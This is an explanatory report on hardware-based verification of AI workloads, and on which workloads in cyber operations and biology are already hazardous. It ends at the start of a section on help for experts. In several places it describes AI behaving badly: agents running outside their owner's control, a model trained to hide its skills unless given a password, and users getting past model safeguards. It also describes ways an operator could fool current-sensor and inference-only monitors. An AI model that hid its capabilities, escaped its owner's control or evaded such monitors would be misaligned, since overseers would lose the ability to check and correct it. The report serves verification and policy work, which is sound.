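# Hazardous AI workloads and the timing of hardware-based verification

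## What hardware verification is and why its timing is a problem

Hardware-based verification of AI means using computing equipment, or instruments attached to it, to check another party's claims about its AI activity. Most proposals are meant for international agreements. Two states that distrust each other might both promise to limit some kind of AI development, and each would want evidence that the other was keeping the promise. A regulator could use the same methods on a company, and a chip maker could use some of them to find out where its exports ended up. The stronger methods are not yet ready for large-scale use and will take from months to many years to build, and the dangers that would justify them may arrive first. Anyone who wants these checks therefore has to decide when to start building them before knowing exactly which AI activities they will need to cover.

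### Chips, racks and data centres

Modern AI runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations in parallel. The computing power these chips supply is called *compute*. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A typical server holds eight GPUs, along with ordinary processors that send them work, and servers are stacked in racks. Newer designs treat the whole rack as one machine. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which the cloud company CoreWeave described in June 2026, puts 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in a single rack, according to Converge Digest. Very fast links connect the GPUs within a rack, and slower networks connect the racks. A data centre is a building or campus full of racks, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. The largest hold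 a hundred thousand AI chips or more.

A *workload* is a job on these chips. The largest individual workloads are usually pre-training runs, in which a developer feeds a new model huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Pre-training needs such fast links because the chips must constantly exchange their adjustments to stay in sync.

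Post-training comes next and shapes what the model can do and how it behaves. In much of it, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the chip time. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, and leaves the weights unchanged. One copy of a large model may occupy one or more servers, but separate copies need little communication with each other.

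### Why look at the hardware

An agreement on AI could try to govern data, algorithms or people, but hardware is easier to govern. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons. The compute used for the most capable models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold, so a few machines are not enough to build a frontier model. The sites required need land and a great deal of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them, whereas anyone who has a file of model weights can easily copy it. Inspectors can also count chips and know roughly how fast each one works. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so a verification scheme needs the cooperation of relatively few firms.

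These are good reasons to begin with hardware, but weaker grounds for expecting a complete count of chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, yet *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al.) points out that the best consumer graphics cards, which nobody tracks in the same way, are nearly as powerful as specialised AI chips. Even a complete count would not show what the chips are being used for. The same chips can run a chatbot one day and train its successor the next, with no visible change from outside the building.

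### One claim and some ways to check it

A state might declare that a data centre only runs AI models and does not train them. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives almost exactly this claim as its first example. Verifying such a claim is attractive because countries could stop training stronger models while businesses and hospitals kept using the ones they had. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, contrasts this kind of check with *training verification*, which would let some training continue under agreed limits, such as a cap on FLOP, and is arguably harder.

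The state making the claim is the *prover*, and the state checking it is the *verifier*. An honest prover wants the verifier to believe the claim, but it also has secrets on those machines, such as model weights, customers' data and perhaps military work, so it will not let foreign inspectors read everything. The technical problem is to establish one fact about the data centre while revealing as little else as possible.

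The crudest method is to limit the speed of the cables between chips. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty against superintelligence, relies on the fact that training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster links than inference. Chips connected by slow cables can still run models, but large-scale training on them is impractical. An inspector can check the cables without seeing any data.

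Verifiers could also monitor electric current, because training and inference draw it in different patterns. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil that senses current from outside the wire to record 23.4 hours of a GPU idling, training and running inference. He fitted a statistical model to the permitted work only, so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training under five kinds of disguise. When the operator hid training by alternating it with declared inference, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and it gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a strong result for a cheap sensor, though at the same rate 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A worse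 weakness is that if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording what permitted work looks like, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of trouble.

A third method keeps a record of the data itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes network taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short string that in practice matches only one piece of data and does not reveal its contents. The verifier can later pick records at random and demand the original data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related design in which machines with no outside connection examine the originals. The verifier's equipment there can rerun the declared model and check whether it produces the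 recorded output. A prover who had been secretly training a model would have traffic or chip time that the declared model could not account for.

Finally, a chip can produce an *attestation*, a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, location, software or work. Recent Nvidia chips can already produce some attestations as part of confidential computing, a commercial security feature that lets people run agreed code on data they cannot see. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the parties inspected the code together and then ran it on data that each kept private. Harack thinks this approach is good enough for ordinary commercial models, but would not rely on it against a great power that tried hard to break it.

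A function in or attached to AI hardware that reports or limits how the hardware is used is usually called a *hardware-enabled mechanism*. The current sensor, the tap and the attesting chip are all examples. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that such mechanisms could also report how much compute a job used, what data went into it and which training techniques the developer chose.

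Even a flawless check of a single data centre would leave gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Sensors on declared racks help with the first task but can do little to detect a site that nobody has disclosed. Confirming that a monitored site only runs models would also not rule out its use in training, because the attempts a model makes during post-training are themselves inference. A prover could generate those attempts at the monitored site and send them to another, where the weights are updated.

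### From proposals to pilots

The field is about six years old. Amodo dates it to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published in 2020, a month before OpenAI's GPT-3. In it, Brundage, Avin and colleagues from companies, universities and think tanks called for using computer security, hardware and cryptography to make AI development verifiable. In 2024 attention turned to chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the general case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and in *Secure, Governable Chips* the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building controls into the chips. Longer studies followed in 2025, including those by Harack and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues, who tried to work out which checks could support which agreements and what was still missing.

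In 2026 people began to assemble verification equipment. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to fit sixteen H100 chips with several kinds of check and let an independent team attack them. The company acknowledges that this "is not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips.

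Demand for hardware verification has grown faster than the equipment for it. In July, staff at the leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company could credibly slow down alone, since less cautious rivals would pull ahead. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that in December Nvidia began requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run its verification tool. The requirement is meant to catch the diversion of chips to restricted countries, which is much easier than determining what the chips are computing.

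### The timing problem

The *lead time* of a check is the time from the decision to build it until it works on enough hardware to matter. Harack and colleagues estimate that devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work. New functions inside the chip would take several years, because manufacturers must design and produce a new generation of chips and then wait for it to make up a meaningful share of the world's stock. They judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree more widely about hardware checks that rival states could rely on. The optimists expect production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists think it is impossible. Several months also looks optimistic beside Lucid Computing's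 schedule, which allows a year and a half for two servers, and it takes longer to find out whether a capable opponent can fool a device than to build one.

Some forecasts suggest that the hazards could arrive before verification is ready. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a debate between two AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, on how soon AI might speed up its own development and surpass every human expert. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil puts the chance of this before 2029 at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. A two-year project, the most optimistic lead time, would finish at the end of 2028 if it began in December 2026. Even then, on Erdil's forecast, there is about a one in five chance that verification would come too late for this hazard. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote,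 gives a looser range of one to ten years for AI smarter than people, so a five-year programme could finish in ample time or too late to be useful.

A check built early relies on a guess about the hazard, which is a reason not to build every check now. Slow cables are a good barrier while training needs fast links between chips, but Harack and colleagues plan for a world in which developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Slow cables would then do little to prevent it. An inference-only check would pass a data centre in which thousands of copies of an approved model were doing dangerous work. Lui's warning against staking most technical and political effort on that one check is therefore sound, even if it turns out to be the easiest to build. Some designers hope to avoid the guess with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, devices whose rules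 the parties could change later, but these also have long lead times.

Building hardware verification too early risks more than wasted money. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. A state that aims its checks at the wrong target accepts those risks for little benefit. Building verification too late leaves hazards unchecked and also limits how governments can respond. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, observes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to come back on. Without them, governments facing an emergency would have to choose between a shutdown and no measure at all.

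A sensible decision about when to start therefore needs four estimates. The first is when the hazard will arrive, given as a probability distribution because nobody knows the date. The second is how much compute the hazard takes. Baker and colleagues design their checks for jobs that occupy thousands of chips for months, so those checks would miss a danger that needed only a few dozen chips. The third is the lead time of the check. The fourth is the harm from starting a year too early and from starting a year too late, because either could be far worse than the other. Each hazard needs its own estimates, because training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and running a large fleet of AI researchers may become dangerous years apart, on very different amounts of hardware.

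## List the workloads and decide what would make each hazardous

All four estimates depend on the workload, so the planner first needs a list. Eight kinds cover most of the workloads that matter. Some produce a model that could later cause severe harm, and others cause harm while they run. The most common kind, ordinary inference, is nearly always harmless but uses the same chips as the others.

### Jobs that produce a dangerous model

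*Frontier pre-training* is meant to produce a model that matches or beats the best existing models. The danger comes from the finished weights, which people can copy and use for years, rather than from the run itself. *Large-scale post-training* can add new skills, such as carrying out long computer tasks without help, so a model that tested as harmless after pre-training may need testing again.

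*Retraining an open model to remove its safeguards* is usually a much smaller job. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer has usually trained it to refuse some requests, such as help with weapons, but a little further training can undo this. Harack and colleagues think such changes are nearly impossible to govern fully once the weights have spread, because they take so little computing power. The retraining mostly opens up knowledge the model already had, so the job is about as hazardous as the model it starts from.

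### Jobs that do harm while they run

An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In the workload *agents run at scale for cyber operations*, thousands of copies of an agent might work at once, searching for flaws in widely used software and breaking into the systems that run it.

*Biological design and advice* covers general language models that might coach someone through making a pathogen, and specialised models, trained on genetic or protein sequences, that might propose a new one. A specialised model can be dangerous even if it scores badly on general tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, therefore calls for closer testing of any model specially trained on chemical or biological data, even if it is otherwise weak.

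*Agents running outside their owner's control* are copies of a model that keep working, or start new jobs, without permission from the people responsible for them. They might run on stolen or rented chips, or inside the developer's own data centre. The prover could honestly declare everything it knew about and still be wrong, whereas verification usually assumes that a cheating prover knows what it is hiding.

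*Automated AI research inside a laboratory* belongs in both groups. It is mostly inference, as agents read results and write code, but it also includes many training experiments. It can produce better models and also ideas, such as a more efficient training method. Such a method may fit in a short file, and once it is out, it lowers the compute that every later developer needs. METR treats this work as hazardous when it could advance AI faster than safety measures can keep up.

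*Ordinary inference* is everything else, such as translation, customer service and help with programming. Anyone checking for the hazardous kinds of inference has to find them within this much larger volume of work.

### How early a check has to come

When a job produces a model, the harm comes later, which leaves some time to act. Before training starts, a verifier can examine the planned data, algorithms and settings, and could keep the chips locked until it approves the plan. But the verifier cannot tell from the plan what the finished model will be able to do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can predict these confidently before training, so they limit FLOP instead.

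During training, a verifier can test unfinished versions of the model and stop the run if something dangerous appears. Harack and colleagues expect that only cheap, quick and automated tests would be practical then, because the verifier would have to repeat them so often. After training, the verifier has time for thorough tests, but any dangerous model already exists by then. That may be tolerable if the weights are still locked inside a guarded building, but it is too late if someone has already copied them.

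Checks therefore need to happen before the weights could leave the developer's control or be put to use. Under METR's template, for example, a developer must have security against theft in place before it builds a model that crosses a danger threshold, and safeguards against misuse before it releases one. If the model can automate AI research, the developer must also make a case for safety before its own staff use it, because the hazard begins with internal use. For an open model, the last good chance for a check is before the original developer publishes the weights.

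Jobs that do harm as they run leave less time for verification. A check afterwards can expose the culprit and may deter others, but it cannot undo the attack. How well it deters depends on how many requests the harm requires. Suppose a verifier examines a random 1% of requests and always recognises a bad one. An attacker who needs 1,000 requests for a hacking campaign is almost certain to have at least one examined, but someone who needs only 20 answers about a pathogen has an 82% chance of having none examined. Random sampling is therefore much better at catching a state that cheats on a large scale than at catching a rare request that could kill thousands of people, which it will probably miss.

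The necessary checks also change once a dangerous model exists. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish between the abilities to restrict training, post-training and inference. They argue that if dangerous systems have already been trained, governments would need to concentrate on inference, and tools that only restrict training would matter less. This strengthens Lui's case against relying on inference-only verification.

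### Five tests for each entry

The first test is severity. METR suggests thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as one possible definition of catastrophe. The next test is uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what a person could do with other available tools. METR proposes measuring it by giving people without specialist training safe tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Removing the safeguards from an open model therefore adds no uplift if an equally capable model without safeguards is already free to download.

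Severity and uplift together determine whether a workload is hazardous. The remaining tests help decide what to do about it. The number of actors able to run the job and the compute it takes determine how many sites a verifier must watch. Hardware verification is the right tool only if the hardware gives some sign that distinguishes the job from harmless work. The table applies these tests, assuming the model involved is capable enough to be dangerous.

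| Workload | Severity | Uplift | Who could run it | Compute | Can hardware tell it from harmless work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier pre-training | Very high, through the finished model | High if the model surpasses all others | A few companies and states | Thousands of chips for weeks or months | Largely, by its size and pattern |
| Large-scale post-training | Very high, through the finished model | High if it adds dangerous skills | Anyone with a strong model and many chips | Varies widely | Partly, since much of it is inference |
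| Automated AI research | Very high, through faster progress | High once it outpaces human staff | Leading laboratories at first | Many model copies, plus experiments | Poorly; it resembles ordinary programming |
| Agents for cyber operations | High | Depends on the tools attackers already have | Anyone with access to a capable model | From one server to thousands | No; defensive work looks the same |
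| Biological design and advice | Very high | Advice helps novices most, design helps experts | Anyone with access to a capable model | Small | No; medical research looks the same |
| Removing safeguards from open models | Depends on the model | None if an unguarded equal exists | Very many people | Small | It shows as training, but the purpose does not |
| Agents outside their owner's control | Very high | Does not apply, as no person is being helped | Nobody has to choose to | A server or more per copy of a large model | Only as work that nobody declared |
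| Ordinary inference | Low | Little that is dangerous | Almost anyone | Very large in total | It is the harmless work |

Hardware verification is best suited to the workloads at the top of the table. Frontier pre-training could cause severe harm, and the runs are rare, huge and fairly easy to recognise. Biological advice may be just as harmful, but many people could request it and it leaves no distinctive mark on the chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that power measurements can distinguish training, inference and non-AI work on a single chip with 97% accuracy, but these categories don't reveal a workload's purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary as models gain more from extra computation at the time of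 use.

### One model, one set of chips, two customers

The last test can be hard to apply to cyber operations. A server in a declared data centre might run a model that both governments have approved. A hospital's security team could send the model the code of a program its staff use to log in from home, and ask it to find a flaw and write a short exploit to prove the flaw is real. An hour later, an extortion gang could send the same code with the same request and get the same answer.

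Measurements on the chips would not distinguish the two jobs, because both draw the same current and use the same number of operations. An attestation would correctly show that the approved model was running both times. A network tap combined with a rerun of the model would give the verifier much more information, including the words of the request and the answer, but those are also the same for both jobs. Harack and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that the context is what matters. The model doesn't have that context either, so training it to behave well does not solve the problem, since it can only help both customers or refuse both.

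The jobs differ in who is asking, whether they have permission, and what they do next. If the gang has its agents break into the hospital from the data centre, the data centre's traffic will include connections to the hospital's computers. A verifier could compare these with a list of systems the customer is allowed to test. If the gang uses the exploit from somewhere else, the data centre's traffic won't include these connections.

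One response is to restrict the skill to trusted users. METR suggests considering this when a model could do catastrophic damage out of proportion to its value for defence, and Harack and colleagues describe declared rules that would treat authenticated security companies differently from other customers. Hardware could help confirm that the data centre enforces those rules, but somebody still has to decide who counts as a security company. Within one country, a national regulator can do that. Most treaty proposals concern rival states, where the method is weakest because the state vouching for the customers is also the one under inspection, and it could give its own military hackers the right credentials.

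Records can help later. In the design in Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the verifier can re-examine old traffic with better software. If the gang attacked a month later, investigators could search the stored requests for the exploit. They would find the hospital's request as well as the gang's and would have to work out which customer was responsible, but they would be much better off than with no record.

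For work of this kind, the more promising approach is to decide whether the model is too dangerous for general access, and to use hardware to check that it runs only where the access rules apply. Using hardware to judge each request is unlikely to help much.

### Where published schemes draw the line

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues aims to prevent superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would restrict training mainly by the amount of FLOP used. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training above 10²³ FLOP on models that predate the agreement. Runs between 10²² FLOP and these limits would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would have access to the code and data and would allow only listed techniques. Smaller runs would need no approval. Sixteen H100 chips, which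 together cost around $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week.

Models could still improve through better algorithms, so the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It allows exceptions in areas such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing.

FLOP limits are clear in advance, and inspectors can check them without agreeing on what counts as dangerous. But they depend on recognising training when it happens. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) finds that many proposals for governing compute assume this can be done. FLOP limits also leave out much of the inventory. Using an existing model for cyberattacks breaks no training limit. Research on drug discovery is expressly encouraged, though some of the same models might help to design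 a pathogen. Removing safeguards would usually fall below the lower threshold. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per word fragment, 10²² FLOP would retrain a model with 100 billion weights on about 17 billion word fragments, which is surely far more than the job needs.

Automated AI research is a subtler gap. The ban on research would cover it, but the draft relies heavily on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors for enforcement, on the grounds that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. If AI systems do most of the research, there are fewer people to interview. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking for dangerous inference is much harder than checking for the creation of a new model, and may become impossible. Their approach rests on the judgement that the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to advance superintelligence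 through inference alone, so anyone adopting it now would have to make that judgement again.

Cankaya's overview proposes rules based on lists of approved models and forbidden uses instead of compute totals. A model would have to pass agreed tests before anyone used it, even inside the company that made it. Some uses would be forbidden for every model, such as covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping unapproved users in high-risk fields like biological weapons. Cankaya argues that total FLOP, or the share of chip time spent on training, is too little evidence of whether a state is following such rules. The hardest violation to catch would be an approved model put to a forbidden use, and a system able to catch that should also catch unapproved models and secret training.

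This covers more of the inventory than FLOP limits do, but it requires much harder decisions. Checking whether a model is on a list is mechanical, but Cankaya accepts that deciding whether its output shows a forbidden use takes judgement. The proposed inspectors are AI systems, and cheats might learn to fool them. The example rules also require developers to report models during and after training and to get approval before using them, but not before training them. A developer could therefore obey every rule and still end up with a dangerous model in storage, where a thief might reach it.

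Barnett and colleagues include thresholds based on what models can do. Governments would define measurable capability levels, such as a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help, and reaching a level would trigger a set response, such as a halt in development. These thresholds track the hazard most closely, and they do not become obsolete when developers learn to do more with less compute. However, they do not distinguish the hospital from the gang, and they are harder to put into practice. Barnett and colleagues rate compute thresholds as ready to use but say capability thresholds still need significant work. A capability test can be run only once a model exists, and a dishonest developer could train the model to hide its skills unless the prompt contains a password.

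A developer can use FLOP to decide when to test its models and capability levels to decide how to respond. Under METR's template, a developer whose models are near the danger thresholds repeats the full set of tests whenever training uses at least four times as much effective compute as the last tested model, and at least every six months. Before scaling up, it must use earlier results to argue that the next model will not cross a threshold without protections in place.

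OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He suggested that developers compare models by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity describes the model itself, so a developer can't evade a perplexity limit by training more efficiently. But it is a general measure, and two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly in how much they would help someone attack a power grid, depending on their post-training.

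None of these lines does much about small jobs on private hardware. The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, which is enough to run a copy of many large models. Barnett and colleagues list monitoring of consumer computers among the measures that lack working prototypes.

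## Judge which workloads are hazardous already

We now have enough evidence to judge three of the listed kinds of work: cyber operations, biological advice and design, and agents that exceed their instructions. Much of it comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model and what they found. The rest comes from government institutes, security companies and a few controlled trials. The evidence is strongest for cyber operations, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. It is weaker for biology, where a person has to do the laboratory work.

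### Cyber operations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability partly with *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, though it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weakness for the model to find. The model started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrator control of the research section without human help.

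AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range every time they completed a run, and that an older one never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the successes at 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. The models also went beyond known attacks by forming hypotheses about the defences, running experiments to test them and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

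*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several limits of the test. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended and let them skip a stage of the attack. AISI also turned off one set of Windows protections because it would not work properly in the simulation. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

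Probably the most important limit is that no person or AI system was watching Zero Energy's network for intruders and responding, though its machines had automated protection. Real defenders vary widely. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, describes an exercise in which hackers working for the US cybersecurity agency CISA got into both a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly isolated the intruders and shut them out, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Zero Energy is therefore a reasonable guide to the danger for organisations like the government one, but may be little guide to the danger for those like the water facility.

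The result is an underestimate for other reasons too. AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve performance. It also did not measure how much the model helps a human attacker.

OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's rules require safeguards at this level even for internal use. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish. AISI says its results support the rating.

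OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on real software. Its experts gave the model the source code of a widely used web browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. They supervised it for safety but gave it no hints. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It produced a working attack on the kernel within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

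An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. On its FrontierCyber test of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top difficulty category. The company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

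This makes one part of the case for the Critical rating look weak, but it does not refute the rating. OpenAI's first condition requires many systems, and a browser and a kernel are only two. The second condition has better support because Zero Energy tested almost exactly the ability it requires, although in a simulation with no defenders.

Some published scores are less informative than they look. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in a browser component, but memory inflated that score. OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws during training, and in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore assembled a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still did far better than its predecessor on this set, an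 improvement that memory cannot explain, and it also found two new flaws.

These tests measure ability, not damage. The damage from taking over one small company's network would fall far short of METR's suggested threshold of billions of dollars. But $100,000 would pay for roughly 600 attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, and a flaw in a popular browser exposes everyone who uses it. These models could therefore probably cause severe harm if an attacker had them without safeguards. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws first, so the size of the harm would depend on how quickly they did so.

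OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Astra's weights private, so an attacker cannot remove its safeguards as they could with an open model. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, and later measured smaller gaps. AISI warns that these results don't show whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

### Biology

A language model can hack a network by itself, but it can't grow a virus without a person to do the laboratory work. Judging a model hazardous in biology therefore requires evidence that its advice changes what a person can do in the laboratory.

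AI models can answer difficult virology questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 56% on a set of 322 such questions, and OpenAI estimates that an expert at the 80th percentile would score 31%.

Novices can also use this knowledge to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments tried to solve difficult problems on a computer. Some could use several leading models from 2025, and others could use only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question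 and could not use AI. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

The laboratory results are much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the procedures. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the safety filters off.

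Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but this difference just missed statistical significance. They also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

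The participants' experience helps explain the result. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often supplied wrong sequences and materials for the cloning task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

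### Whether test scores predict laboratory success

Hong and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between test scores and real-world usefulness. Zhang and colleagues reach the more worrying conclusion that more people can now get the rare knowledge needed to attempt harm. Both could be right, since they measured different things. A person may correctly answer a question about a failed experiment and still be unable to carry out the experiment. The laboratory trial deserves more weight on the narrower question of whether a novice could finish the work, because it tested this directly.

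The main argument against relying on it is that the participants may have been bad at *elicitation*, which means getting the best performance out of a model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. A determined attacker with more practice might therefore learn more than a typical volunteer. The laboratory trial offers some evidence against this argument. All its participants had four hours of training in using AI, and those who used the models more heavily were not detectably better at growing cells. That comparison covered only one task, though, so it isn't conclusive.

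The trial is also becoming dated. It tested the best models available in mid-2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra. Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to detect anything but a very large effect on completion. The trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026.

Trials could also overstate or understate AI's real effects, and GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* notes that nobody yet knows which. It suggests running new trials about every six months to check the faster, cheaper tests, and says the main obstacle is finding people who can organise the trials, not the cost.

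OpenAI has responded to this uncertainty by treating GPT-6 Astra as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The model passed the company's thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, though OpenAI thinks two of those tests are becoming too easy to be useful. On the fourth, which asks for corrections to published procedures, it scored at most 45%, below the expert threshold of 54%. OpenAI says further laboratory trials might change the rating. The rating is therefore best understood as a precaution, not a finding that novices can now make weapons.

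Safeguards also make one of those scores hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical know-how, below the expert threshold of 80%, but it declined to answer many of them fully. OpenAI counted each of those as correct to get an upper limit of 90%, which is above the threshold. The model's real ability probably lies between the two scores, and a user who got past the refusals would see it.

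Anthropic made a precautionary decision of its own in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3. According to Zhang and colleagues, it did so partly because its internal trials of the model had found notable uplift for novices on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. They also point out that earlier uplift studies sometimes had as few as eight to ten participants, so their results were very uncertain.

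### Help for experts

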